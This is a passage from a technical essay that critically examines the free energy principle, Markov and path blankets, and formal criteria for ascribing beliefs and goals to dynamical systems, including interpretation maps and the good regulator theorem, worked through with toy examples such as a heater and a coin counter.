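The mathematics behind the bound is standard, but "small" means small relative to the largest possible index. Suppose each product is +1 or −1 with equal odds. With 100 products, the sum is typically about 10, a tenth of the maximum. With 10,000, it is typically about 100, a hundredth of the maximum. The ratio has fallen, but the sum has grown tenfold. By Heins and Da Costa's formula, the dependence between inside and outside is proportional to the sum, so a small ratio does not show that the dependence is weak. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the result concerns relative blanketedness,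 but holds that this is enough to prove the conjecture.

Weak dependence between individual pairs of variables can also add up. Suppose 10,000 internal variables each have a correlation of only 0.01 with an external variable, given the boundary, and their errors are independent. Their average then has a correlation of 0.71 with that external variable. Brains and cells pool weak signals in this way all the time, so a boundary that is approximately a blanket for each pair of variables can be very far from one for the whole system.

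The claim about "almost every system" also depends on the assumptions. The probability is over random choices of Q and H, and Sakthivadivel justifies taking the products to average zero by arguing that fast interactions cancel out when we look at a system's slow, stable properties. He grants that these assumptions pick out "a more particular class of complex systems". An organism's couplings are not random, because evolution favoured sense organs and nerves that carry information about the outside to the inside. This is the kind of dependence that is rare under the theorem's assumptions. Sakthivadivel also asks for blankets only around the properties we wish to measure, on some timescale, which gives the modeller a good deal of freedom in finding one.

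He also argues informally that two interacting systems with no blanket between them would mix until their statistics were identical and we could not tell them apart. But two systems can be statistically dependent and still have different statistics. In the one-way chain, the outside has a variance of 1 and the inside a variance of 1.875, so anyone with long records of both could tell them apart, even though b is not a steady-state blanket.

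### Screening by history

Some of the same researchers have since moved to path blankets, which involve the boundary's whole history. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) derives them directly from the absence of direct coupling, without needing a steady state or the split into two kinds of flow. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) likewise defines an agent's boundary as a blanket between processes that unfold over time.

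The proof is short. Divide time into very small steps, and let s and a be the sensory and active states. The noise on each group is independent, so the probability of the system's next state is a product of four factors:

P(next η | η, s, a) × P(next s | η, s, a) × P(next a | s, a, μ) × P(next μ | s, a, μ).

The probability of a whole history, given the starting state, is the product of these factors over all the steps. When the histories of s and a are held fixed, the first two factors depend only on the outside's history, and the last two only on the inside's. The product therefore splits into a part for the outside and a part for the inside, which is what conditional independence requires.

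In the one-way chain, the memory μ is an average of the sensor's readings that gives older ones less weight, plus noise of its own. The sensor's full record determines the average, and the noise is independent of the world, so conditioning on that record reduces the correlation of −0.04 to zero.

The proof does require each boundary variable to receive direct influence from one side only. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write the boundary as a single group that both sides can influence. They explain the independence by saying that a recorded boundary acts as a known driving force on two separate systems. But the record is also evidence about what pushed the boundary. If inside and outside both push the same noisy variable, its history is a collider, like the bell that rings when either coin lands heads. The boundary in our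 symmetric example is of this kind, so the results for the two examples are opposite:

| What the observer knows | Correlation in the one-way chain | Correlation in the symmetric system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the boundary | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| The boundary's present state | −0.04 | 0 |
| The boundary's history up to now | 0 | −0.05 |

When sensory and active states are separate, as in Friston's four-way division, path blankets do follow from the absence of direct coupling. They also accommodate agents' memories better. Under an exact steady-state blanket, an agent's internal states carry no information about the outside beyond what its boundary carries at that moment. But a squirrel with its eyes shut may remember where it buried a nut even though nothing in the present state of its senses or muscles reveals the place, so its boundary is not a steady-state blanket. A path blanket allows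 for such memories because the history of the squirrel's senses and muscles includes the burying.

However, a path blanket adds very little to the equations we started with. Beck and Ramstead concede that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems". They also accept that systems with the right influences missing do not generally have steady-state blankets. If we already know which variables influence which, a path blanket restates this in terms of probability, and it does so equally for a squirrel and a thermometer in a bucket of water.

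A path blanket also describes what an observer could infer from a complete recording, which the agent does not have. In the equations of motion, an agent's next move depends on the present values of its sensory, active and internal states, so it can use the past only to the extent that its internal states have retained it. An embedded agent is too small to store its boundary's full history. The memory in the one-way chain keeps a single number, in which older readings count for less. Friston's original argument that internal states hold beliefs about external states starts from the boundary's present state, so it does not automatically apply to a boundary that makes inside and outside conditionally independent only given its history.

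## Does a Markov blanket make the inside a model of the outside?

According to the free energy principle, if a system has a steady-state blanket, we can read its internal states as beliefs about the external ones. These beliefs are based on how the internal and external states vary together, which they can do because both vary with the boundary. This is consistent with the definition of a blanket, which requires only that once we know the state of the boundary, the internal states give us no further information about the external ones.

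### From boundary states to beliefs

Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, set out the argument in steps. We can follow them in the symmetric system, which has an exact blanket:

dη/dt = −2η + b + noise

db/dt = η − 2b + μ + noise

dμ/dt = b − 2μ + noise.

As before, η is outside, b is the boundary and μ is inside.

The argument starts with the expected external state and the expected internal state for each boundary state b, which are the average values of η and μ when the boundary is in that state. In this system both are b/2, so when b is 2, η and μ each average 1. The distributions are bell curves, so these are also the most likely values.

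A linking map σ then takes each expected internal state to the expected external state for the same boundary state. Here the two expected states are equal, so σ(μ) = μ.

The map lets us assign a belief to every internal state. The belief is a bell curve centred on σ(μ), and its variance is that of η given b, here 0.5. An internal state of 1 therefore counts as the belief that the outside is at 1, give or take 0.7.

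We can now score an internal state by its variational free energy,

F(b, μ) = D(b, μ) − ln p(b, μ),

where D is the divergence between this belief and the true distribution of η given b. In our system, apart from a constant,

F = 2(μ − b/2)² + b²/2.

For any given b, this is lowest at μ = b/2, the expected internal state, and there the belief is exactly right.

Without noise, the internal state μ changes at the rate −2(μ − b/2), which always lowers the free energy F. If the boundary state b jumps from 0 to 2 and stays there, μ rises from 0 towards 1 and F falls from 4 to 2. The inside appears to have detected a change outside and updated its belief.

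Da Costa and colleagues extend this to action by dividing the boundary into sensory and active states. For any sensory state, the expected active state also minimises free energy, so the system seems to act to return to a target. They connect this with the feedback methods used in more than 90 per cent of engineered controllers. Our heater uses one of these methods when it adds up past errors in temperature. However, an engineer chooses 20 degrees for a reason, while the target here is just the average of the steady state, which any system with this kind of steady state has.

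The whole argument needs these premises:

- The system follows fixed equations of motion with random noise and has a steady state. Da Costa and colleagues assume a bell curve and suggest approximating other shapes by one.
- The boundary is a steady-state blanket.
- Each boundary state has one most likely internal state and one most likely external state.
- Boundary states that share an expected internal state also share an expected external state. Otherwise there is no linking map.
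- The belief that belongs to an internal state is the one we get from the linking map.
- No solenoidal flow connects the external and sensory states with the internal and active ones. Otherwise the slope of the free energy may not give the direction in which the inside moves.
- The agent's own noise is negligible, or we describe only its average or most likely behaviour.

The premise about belief is a definition. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* says that we can "stipulatively define" the belief as the true distribution of external states given sensory states.

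### When is there a linking map?

The map fails if the inside discards information needed to distinguish between external states. Suppose a cell has some receptors for a sugar and others for a poison, but its internal chemistry responds only to the total number of occupied receptors. Plenty of sugar then produces the same expected internal state as plenty of poison, so no function of that state can return the correct answer in both cases.

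Da Costa and colleagues show that a map almost always exists if there are at least as many internal variables as boundary variables and we pick the links between them at random. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* also requires a distinct active state for each sensory state. Both internal and active states must then outnumber sensory states, so it applies straightforwardly only to "large particles". A human eye has over 100 million light-sensitive cells, while the body has about 600 muscles. Whether a person qualifies may therefore depend on whether the modeller counts muscles, muscle fibres or molecules.

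Where a linking map does exist, it is weak evidence of belief. Aguilera and colleagues point out that the map does not require a blanket. In the one-way chain from world to sensor to memory, the sensor's present state b is not a steady-state blanket. But given b, the expected state of the world is b/3 and the expected state of the memory is 7b/12, so multiplying the expected memory state by 4/7 gives the expected world state. Similarly, ice-cream sales and swimming accidents both rise in hot weather, so there is a map from expected sales to expected accidents, but that is no reason to conclude that an ice-cream stall has beliefs about swimmers.

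### Which state holds the belief?

In Friston's original 2013 version, the actual internal state determined the belief, which was supposed to match the true distribution of external states. Noise makes this impossible in our example. When b is 2, the correct belief is always centred on 1, but μ lies below 0.3 or above 1.7 about a third of the time, and a belief that depends only on μ has to move with it. In general, a belief that depends only on the inside can match a distribution that depends only on the boundary at all times only if neither ever changes, in which case the boundary carries no information about the outside.

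Biehl and colleagues found two faults in the original proof: some systems with blankets have no belief of the required kind, and in others such a belief exists but can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. Friston had argued that the divergence between the two beliefs must be at its minimum of zero because it has no slope with respect to the internal and active states. But a slope of zero everywhere only means that the divergence is constant in those directions, and that constant need not be zero. Biehl and colleagues write in their abstract that the belief must be exact whenever Friston's lemma holds, but the proof in the body of their paper shows that this doesn't follow.

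Newer versions, including that of Da Costa and colleagues, avoid both faults by using the expected internal state instead of the actual one. The belief is then exact by construction. But the expected internal state is a function of the boundary state, so Biehl and colleagues question whether the inside encodes the belief. We could calculate the expected internal state from the boundary state alone.

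The difference between expected and actual states can be large. Suppose three observers try to guess η in the symmetric system:

| How the observer guesses η | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| From the boundary, using b/2 | 0.50 |
| Always guessing the long-run average, 0 | 0.75 |
| From the actual internal state, using the linking map | 1.00 |

The observer who trusts the inside's "beliefs" does worse than the one who ignores everything. The internal state carries some information about the outside, since guessing μ/3 would reduce the error to 0.67. But under the linking map, every random fluctuation inside counts as information about the outside.

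*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* deals with the noise by considering only "precise particles", whose own fluctuations are very small. It argues that single neurons are noisy but the average activity of thousands has almost no noise. If their fluctuations are independent, averaging 10,000 neurons does reduce the noise to a hundredth of a single neuron's. This is a reasonable answer for large brains, but it also requires low noise, which a blanket does not guarantee.

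### The average rate and the changing average

Everyone in a town ages one year per year, but the average age may stay at 40 because people are born and die. The average rate of change is then one year per year, while the rate of change of the average is zero. The two differ because the average covers different people at different times.

Aguilera and colleagues found a similar confusion in derivations of the free energy principle. For a given boundary state, the slope of the free energy describes the average rate at which external or internal states change. Earlier papers then used it to describe how the *expected* state changes, and used the same symbol for both. The two can differ because when the boundary moves, the expected state is averaged over a different set of cases.

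In the symmetric system with b at 2, the expected external state is 1. The average rate of change of η is −2 × 1 + 2 = 0, so the free energy slope suggests no change. But the boundary state b is falling at an average rate of 2, and the expected external state is half of b, so the expected external state falls at a rate of 1.

For weakly coupled linear systems, Aguilera and colleagues found that the two rates agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its surroundings without affecting them. In their simulations, even very weak noise made the two descriptions diverge, because the errors accumulated.

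Friston, Da Costa and Parr offer a weaker reading, in which the inference appears only "in expectation". They compare this to how neuroscientists average a brain's responses over many repetitions of a stimulus.

The weaker reading is coherent, but Aguilera and colleagues show that the average rate can still be misleading. They give an example in which a system spirals in towards rest while the average rate points outwards. This happens, for instance, when an external state y and a boundary state b follow

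dy/dt = −1.5y + 1.5b + noise

db/dt = −0.5y − 0.5b + noise.

The expected value of y is again b/2. When b is 2, y averages 1 and rises at an average rate of 1.5. If the expected external state followed this rule, it would grow from 1 to about 20 in two units of time. Instead, b shrinks, and the expected external state falls with it to an average of about 0.07. The rule fails because it leaves out how y and b reached their present values together.

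Aguilera and colleagues compare the weaker reading to the claim that organisms maximise their fitness on average. That claim may be true of a population over many generations, but we can't use it to predict what a particular animal will do next.

Da Costa and colleagues simulated recovery from a shock by starting systems in a very improbable boundary state. Free energy, averaged over many runs, mostly fell as the systems recovered. It can rise for a while if solenoidal flow is strong, and in a system without noise or dissipation it goes up and down forever. They explain the overall fall by noting that probable states have low free energy. We should therefore expect the same fall in anything that returns from unusual conditions to normal ones, such as a hot cup of coffee cooling on a table.

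### Beliefs about histories

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) restates the principle in terms of histories, using a path blanket and without assuming a steady state. Each history of the boundary has a most likely internal history and a probability distribution over external histories. The linking map now takes that internal history to that distribution, so the internal history represents a belief about everything that happened outside over the same period.

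The most likely history is the one that minimises the action, which is the negative logarithm of a history's probability. With the usual kind of noise, the most likely value of each fluctuation is zero, so the most likely history is the one the system would follow without noise.

In the one-way chain, where b is a path blanket, the most likely history of the memory obeys

dμ/dt = b − μ.

If the sensor has read 0 for a long time and then reads 2, the memory is most likely at 1.26 one unit of time later. Conversely, since b = μ + dμ/dt, we can recover every sensor reading from the memory's most likely history, which therefore contains all the evidence about the world that the sensor ever received.

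This version answers the objection about averages. The most likely history obeys the system's own equation of motion, so agents without noise always follow it, as Friston and colleagues note. For these agents, which they call "conservative", the description applies to each individual run.

But the belief now belongs to a whole history, and an agent's present state retains only part of it. Friston and colleagues deal with this by adding velocity, acceleration and further rates of change to the description of the present state. These describe a short stretch of the path, just as we can estimate roughly where a car was a second ago from its position, velocity and acceleration now. This approach requires smoother noise than the earlier version, and in nonlinear systems the approximation is accurate only over short times. It therefore doesn't explain how a squirrel can have a belief about a nut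 it buried last autumn.

The belief is also still correct by definition. In ordinary statistics, a program lowers free energy by bringing a poor belief closer to the right one, but in the derivation of the free energy principle the gap between the two is zero from the start and contributes nothing to the motion. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* therefore asks whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing", meaning a description in terms of purpose that adds nothing to the physics.

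It answers that the equations for the most likely internal path match those of a Bayesian filter, which engineers use to track a hidden quantity from a stream of readings. This mathematical connection explains why engineering methods can help to simulate such systems. But a filter that tracks aircraft by radar contains a model of how aircraft move, which an engineer wrote and may have got wrong. The derivation takes its model from the actual statistics of the system and its surroundings, so the model can't be wrong. It shows that the inside moves like a filter with a perfect model, but not that anything inside serves as the model.

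### The Markov blanket trick

Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) call this style of argument the "Markov blanket trick" and object that it extends the language of Bayesian inference to every domain just by drawing blankets around things. For example, the two pendulum clocks on a beam gradually fall into step. If we treat the beam as a blanket, the expected motion of one pendulum is linked to that of the other, so each pendulum seems to infer what the other is doing. Since this description fits pendulums as well as organisms, it can't explain what is special about organisms.

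The mathematics is also the same for both sides of the boundary. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* points out that we could swap the labels "internal" and "external" and describe the outside as tracking the inside. In our symmetric system, η is exactly as good a model of μ as μ is of η. If this kind of tracking is enough for a bacterium to have beliefs about the pond, it is also enough for the pond to have beliefs about the bacterium.

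Ramstead and colleagues accept this generality. They treat the free energy principle as a modelling method, so a pendulum that fits its definition of a thing is not a counterexample. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which physicists can use to calculate a ball's path, though it isn't a guide to throwing one. Neither principle can be refuted as mathematics, but a scientist who proposes a particular generative model for a particular animal makes a claim that can be false.

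This answers the complaint that the principle covers too much, since physicists don't mind that least action applies to both planets and balls. But a physicist can also write down the same short formula for every ball near the Earth's surface and use it to predict throws that nobody has made yet. To write down the steady-state distribution of an animal and its surroundings, by contrast, we would already need to know how often each combination of their states occurs. In the symmetric system, we derived the beliefs from the equations of motion, and they added no predictions beyond those we could already make from the equations.

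The definition of belief also leaves no room for bad reasoning. Suppose two people see the same dark clouds, of a kind that rain follows 80 per cent of the time. One expects rain, while the other, who is looking forward to a picnic, expects sunshine. Each has a typical brain state when looking at such clouds, and the linking map takes that state to the true statistics of the weather. By this definition, both believe that there is an 80 per cent chance of rain, even though the second expects sunshine.

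The trick objection is therefore convincing against the claim that a Markov blanket is enough for belief in the ordinary sense. If "belief" means only a statistical link between inside and outside, the principle is not a trick, but under that definition pendulums also have beliefs.

### What could the principle predict about agents?

Supporters have suggested several features that might distinguish living things from other systems with blankets. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* associates life with precise particles that respond predictably to their surroundings and show rhythms such as breathing. But the Moon is also large, predictable and rhythmic. The paper's more promising suggestion is that some systems may need a model of the consequences of their actions over time, and that how far ahead this model extends could distinguish different kinds of agent. Da Costa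 and colleagues also suspect that thinking systems differ from simpler ones in how much structure their models have.

Neither proposal follows from the existence of a blanket, so researchers would have to test them on real organisms. Da Costa and colleagues describe how a test could begin, with simultaneous recordings of an organism's internal activity, its sensors and muscles, and its surroundings. Researchers would then check whether the boundary screens the inside from the outside and whether a linking map exists, and either check could fail. In 2021, Da Costa and colleagues called accounting for data from real, complex systems "an outstanding challenge", and their own examples were small simulations.

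Another approach is to propose a generative model and see what behaviour it produces. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* describes a simulated arm that writes by hand. The arm obeys ordinary mechanics, but the agent's model represents a series of points that attract the finger one after another. The agent predicts what it would feel if this were true, and the arm moves to make the predictions come true. One of the agent's internal states responds to downward strokes but not upward ones, both when the agent writes and when it watches the same movements. Mirror neurons in the brain similarly respond to both performed and observed actions.

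This model can be wrong about the world, and it is, since no such points exist. That makes it more like an ordinary belief than anything in the derivation, where the model is the system's true statistics. But it can be wrong because the designers chose the model and built the agent to use it. If experiments showed that people don't control their hands this way, the designers would have to give up their model of handwriting, but the free energy principle would be unaffected.

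## When may an observer ascribe beliefs and goals to a dynamical system?

The simulated writing arm can be wrong about the world because its designers gave it a model. For a system that nobody designed, an observer can propose a model and check whether the system's states change as beliefs under that model should. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) uses this check to define when a system can be interpreted as a Bayesian reasoner. The definition requires neither a steady state nor a Markov blanket.

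### A machine that counts

The definition starts with a machine, which has a set of states, a set of possible inputs and a possibly random rule for how each input changes the state. The observer adds a model, which consists of a set of possible hidden facts and the probability of each input given each fact. The observer also chooses an interpretation map ψ, which assigns each state of the machine a probability distribution over the hidden facts.

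The interpretation is consistent if the assigned beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires. When the machine is in state y, receives input s and moves to state y′, every hidden fact h must satisfy

ψ(h | y′) = P(s | h) × ψ(h | y) / P(s | y),

where P(s | y) is the probability of the input according to the belief assigned to y. This is the version for facts that stay fixed. If they can change, the model also has to say how.

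One of the examples in the paper is a machine that counts coin tosses. Its state is a pair of numbers (i, j), which we can start at (1, 1). Heads adds one to i, and tails adds one to j. Suppose the observer's model is a coin with an unknown chance p of landing heads, and the map assigns state (i, j) a belief whose density is proportional to

p^(i−1) × (1 − p)^(j−1).

At (1, 1), the assigned belief treats every value of p as equally likely. When the coin lands heads, Bayes' theorem multiplies the density by p, so the new density is proportional to p^i × (1 − p)^(j−1). The map assigns this same belief to the machine's next state, (i + 1, j). Tails works the same way, so the interpretation is consistent. After three heads and one tail, the machine is in state (4, 2), and the assigned belief gives heads a probability of 4/6 on the next toss.

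Some maps fail the test. Suppose the observer thinks the coin lands heads either 75 or 25 per cent of the time, and takes i/(i + j) as the machine's probability that the figure is 75. At (1, 1), this probability is 0.5. One toss of heads should raise it to 0.75, but the map assigns only 0.67 to (2, 1).

A different map, which assigns the first coin a probability of 1/(1 + 3^−k) with k = i − j, is consistent for these two coins. Each toss of heads should triple the odds of the first coin, and each toss of tails should divide them by three, so the probability depends only on k.

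The same machine therefore has at least two consistent interpretations, which can differ sharply. In state (31, 29), the machine expects heads with probability 0.52 under the first interpretation. Under the second, it is 90 per cent sure that the coin favours heads, and expects heads with probability 0.70. Both interpretations fit the changes in the counts equally well.

An interpretation can also be trivial, with a model that allows only one possibility, such as that a coin is fair. It then assigns every state the same belief, which never needs to change. Every machine has an interpretation like this, so having one doesn't show that a system has beliefs in any interesting sense.

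### False beliefs and noisy machines

Consistency depends only on the machine, not on what produces its inputs. If someone feeds the counter heads and tails in strict alternation, we can still interpret it as believing that the tosses are independent, although this belief is false and no number of tosses will correct it. Interpretation maps improve on the linking map of the free energy principle because they let us ascribe a false model of the weather to the optimistic picnicker, whereas the linking map gave the picnicker the true statistics.

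The definition still doesn't allow for bad reasoning, because every update must be exactly right. This makes it very sensitive to noise. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with discrete states has only trivial interpretations if every input can take it from any state to any other. A given belief and input allow only one correct updated belief, so every state the machine might move to must carry that updated belief. A counter with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping from any state to any other would therefore have only trivial interpretations, even though it almost always counts correctly.

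Cells and brains are noisy, so this is a serious limitation. Virgo and colleagues expect that a similar condition exists for approximate reasoning, but don't provide one. The definition is also very lenient about inputs to which the assigned belief gives zero probability. If such an input arrives anyway, the next belief can be anything. An observer can therefore explain away a change of state that doesn't fit the interpretation by claiming that the machine was certain this input would never come.

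### Adding goals

A system that only updates beliefs isn't yet an agent. Biehl and Virgo add goals by using POMDPs like the office robot's. They consider a machine whose output depends on its state, and interpret it as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions. Its states must map to beliefs that update correctly, taking its own actions into account, and its output in each state must be the best action for the belief they assign to that state. The hidden states and rewards don't have to exist outside the interpretation, and the machine never observes the rewards.

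Suppose our counter bets on heads when i − j is at least 2, and otherwise doesn't bet. On the two-coin interpretation, the chance of heads is 0.625 when the difference is 1 and 0.70 when it is 2. If a winning bet pays one pound and a losing bet costs two, betting is worthwhile only when the chance of heads is above 2/3. The counter bets in exactly the right states, so we can interpret it as a gambler who wants to make money at these odds. On the unknown-bias interpretation, however, betting in state (31, 29) would be a mistake at the same odds.

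Actions can therefore rule out combinations of beliefs and goals that are consistent with the changes of state. But they can't rule out every uninteresting goal. If every action always earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal.

This work draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett considers the stance justified when, in practice, it predicts better than physics does. Biehl and Virgo instead assume that the observer already knows the machine's physical rule, and ask whether the ascribed beliefs and goals are consistent with that rule.

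### Judging by behaviour alone

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes a system by its policy, which gives the probability of each action after any history of signals and actions, and leaves out the system's internal states. To explain the policy, the observer imagines a teleo-environment, a world that responds to the system's actions and sometimes registers a success. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher chance of at least one success. The system can't see whether it has succeeded.

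As the system acts and receives signals, the observer can update the imagined world, and the rest of an optimal policy remains optimal for the updated version. The update follows Bayes' theorem, except that the observer must also assume that the system has not yet succeeded. For example, suppose a sailor radios for help on channel 1 but can't hear any replies. There is a 90 per cent chance that channel 1 works and the call got through. Otherwise, only channel 2 works. The sailor has enough power for one more call and should make it on channel 2, because a second call matters only if the first one failed. The sailor then acts as if certain that the first call failed.

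Every system is optimal for some imagined world, such as one in which success is guaranteed. A stricter test is whether there is a world for which the system's policy is the *only* optimal one. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy passes this test if and only if it is deterministic. A policy that uses chance is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its success rate is the average of theirs. If the mixture is optimal, each policy in it must be optimal too, so the mixture can't be the only optimal policy. For any deterministic policy, we can imagine a world in which the first departure from it makes success permanently impossible.

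This result is a problem for attempts to identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. A switched-off robot has a deterministic policy of doing nothing, which is the only optimal policy in a world where any movement is disastrous.

Limited memory causes a different problem. Suppose a driver needs to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. Always turning off leads to the wrong exit, and never turning off misses both. The best the driver can do is toss a coin at each exit, which works a quarter of the time. Once the first exit has gone by, the optimal policy for the updated problem is to turn off at the next one, but the driver doesn't know this and tosses the coin again. McGregor and colleagues use a version of this puzzle to show that their guarantee about updating can fail when memory is limited. Embedded agents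 always have limited memory, so we can't assume that the guarantee applies to them.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claim that successful control requires a model, which is a stronger claim than that an observer may ascribe beliefs to a system. In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of some system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. They show that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to the same state in the same way. The responses of such a regulator are therefore a function of the system's state, and this function is what they mean by a model.

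The good regulator theorem is narrower than its title suggests, because it applies only to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple". A regulator that picks at random between two equally good responses doesn't have to be a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to outcomes that involve chance. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the main problem is the definition of a model, which includes systems that don't use an internal model.

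The 2025 theorem by Virgo and colleagues covers every good regulator, but uses a different definition of having a model. The agent and environment form the same closed loop as before. In state x, the agent takes the action r(x). The environment then moves from y to y′ and returns a signal s, and the agent moves to state u(x, s).

The observer chooses a good set G of joint states (x, y), such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 21 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set R with three properties:

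- R contains at least one joint state.
- Every joint state in R is also in G.
- R is forward-closed, which means that a system in R is still in R after the next step.

A system that starts in R therefore stays in G forever.

Beliefs in this theorem are sets of possibilities without probabilities. We can read them directly from the regulating set:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

An agent in state x therefore counts as believing that the environment is currently in one of the states that R pairs with x. Similarly, φ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in G} contains the environment states that satisfy the agent's goal.

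To update a belief, we work out where the agent's action would take each environment state in ψ(x), and discard those that would have sent a different signal. The new belief must include every remaining possibility. It may also include others, because the theorem allows the agent to forget.

By the theorem, an agent regulates its environment using R if and only if its beliefs update correctly, every environment state it considers possible satisfies its goal, and at least one of its states has a non-empty belief.

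The proof matches these conditions to the properties of R. Suppose the agent is in state x and considers y possible, so (x, y) is in R. One step later, the joint state is (u(x, s), y′). If R is forward-closed, this state is also in R, so the agent now considers y′ possible, as correct updating requires. Conversely, if the agent always updates correctly, R is forward-closed. The other two conditions mean that R lies inside G and contains at least one joint state.

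### What does the heater believe?

Our heater has output h, and the outdoor temperature T_out is constant. To fit the theorem, we assume the heater measures the room's temperature and adjusts its output in short, regular steps. We can take the regulating set to be the resting states, in which the room is at 20 degrees and h = 20 − T_out. This set is forward-closed because a system at rest stays at rest. Within the set, each value of h occurs with only one outdoor temperature, so we interpret the heater as certain that it is 20 − h degrees outside, which is 5 degrees when h = 15.

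With this regulating set, the heater's belief never changes while it is regulating. If the outdoor temperature suddenly falls to 0, the room cools, which the heater's belief had ruled out. The theorem then does not constrain what the heater believes next. The heater's output then reaches the right value for the new weather, but the interpretation does not cover this apparent learning.

A larger regulating set gives the heater less certain beliefs. With k = 0.5 and a good set of 19 to 21 degrees, we can use all the states in which

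0.5(T − 20)² + (h − 20 + T_out)² ≤ 0.5.

In the original continuous equations, the left-hand side never increases, so this set is forward-closed, and a nearly identical set works for very short steps. The heater is unchanged, but with this choice of regulating set, an output of h is now the belief that the outdoor temperature is within about 0.7 degrees of 20 − h. If the room is slightly too cold, the output rises and the range of believed temperatures moves down, which is a sensible response to the evidence.

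The theorem also applies to any environment the agent could regulate, even one it is not in. The heater could also regulate a room that loses heat twice as fast, so we may instead interpret the heater as modelling that room. Each output would then stand for a different outdoor temperature.

Virgo and colleagues accept that some of the models their theorem provides are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" about the door can't change, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. They suggest that many systems lie between the two, including Beer's agent that catches circles. Because some models are trivial, the theorem can be true of agents with no apparent model, but Thobani's objection still has force. The theorem doesn't show that an agent needs a model in any sense that would help an engineer build one.

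### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a similar result, the internal model principle. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a type of disturbance must contain a model of whatever produces it. For the heater, the disturbance is a constant outdoor temperature. Once the room reaches 20 degrees, the heater's output stays constant, as the outdoor temperature does. If the outdoor temperature rose and fell every day, this heater would always lag a little behind. To keep the room at exactly 20 degrees, a controller would have to generate a daily cycle itself.

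In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) identify the assumptions of the standard version of the principle. The controller must be able to observe everything about the system it directly controls. The whole system must reach its target from any starting point and stay there, and the controller must then be able to run without responding to its input. They point out that this last assumption fails when a controller has to keep correcting for noise. The standard version also assumes that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one settled state of the whole system, which they find hard to justify.

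In this principle, a model is a map from environment states to controller states. Moving the environment forward and then applying the map must give the same result as applying the map and then moving the controller forward. Baltieri and colleagues reverse the map, so that each controller state represents the set of all environment states that the map sends to it. They prove that these sets update correctly as beliefs, although the controller's observations never affect them. For the settled heater, this again gives the belief that it is 20 − h degrees outside.

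The internal model principle therefore covers only a special case of having beliefs. The 2025 regulator theorem needs none of these extra assumptions and also covers agents like the detective, whose beliefs depend on what they observe.

### Which interpretation is better?

An observer who uses the regulator theorem has to decide where the agent's boundary is, what the agent is trying to do and which regulating set explains its success. The beliefs and goals ascribed to the agent therefore depend partly on the observer's choices, but the system determines whether a particular interpretation is consistent, as the failed map for the coin counter shows. Too many interpretations are consistent, however. McGregor and colleagues say that their framework has no way to rank them, and suspect that the solution involves limits on an agent's memory and computing power.

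One possible criterion is the system's history. If an engineer built the counter to tell two kinds of coin apart, the two-coin interpretation seems right. For an organism, natural selection might play a similar role. But under this criterion, two identical counters would have different beliefs if their builders had different intentions.

We could also prefer interpretations in which beliefs vary with the agent's state and affect what it does. This would count against ascribing beliefs to the doorstop, though nobody has yet worked out how to measure these properties.

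Dennett's criterion, prediction, is the most promising. We can't use the imagined world that punishes every departure from a policy to predict anything new, because we have to know the whole policy to describe that world. The gambler interpretation does better, since we can predict from two coins and one set of odds what the counter will do in infinitely many states. It is useful only while the odds stay the same, though. If they improved, a real gambler would bet more often, but the counter would still wait for a difference of 2. We could reasonably ascribe more of a goal to a system that adjusted its bets to the odds.

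### Comparison with the free energy principle

The regulator theorem grew partly out of an attempt to remove technical assumptions from the free energy principle. The regulating set does a job similar to that of the steady state, since each links the agent's states to states of the environment. Virgo and colleagues don't know whether there is a precise connection. The two approaches start from different premises:

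| | Free energy principle, steady-state version | Interpretation maps | 2025 regulator theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run behaviour | Steady state | No condition | Regulating set |
| Boundary | Steady-state blanket | Inputs given in advance | Inputs and outputs given in advance |
| Source of the model | True statistics of agent and surroundings | Observer's choice | Any environment the agent can regulate |
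| Noise | Allowed | Allowed, but can leave only trivial beliefs | None |

The free energy principle gives an agent one preferred set of beliefs, based on its real surroundings. Interpretation maps can give more than one set, but they allow an agent to be wrong, which is worth the loss of uniqueness for anyone who wants "belief" to keep its ordinary meaning. However, the regulator theorem applies only to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, so it doesn't yet cover the noisy, continuous motion that the free energy principle describes. Extending it to probabilistic systems is not straightforward.

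Interpretation maps also don't specify which physical events count as an agent's inputs and, if it acts, its outputs, which Markov blankets were supposed to do. These have to be identified before an observer can test any interpretation. For a robot, we can look at the wiring, but a living cell has no equivalent wiring. It also replaces the molecules that do its sensing and acting, so the observer has to decide what makes it the same agent from one moment to the next.

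## Can a Markov blanket follow an agent that moves and replaces its parts?

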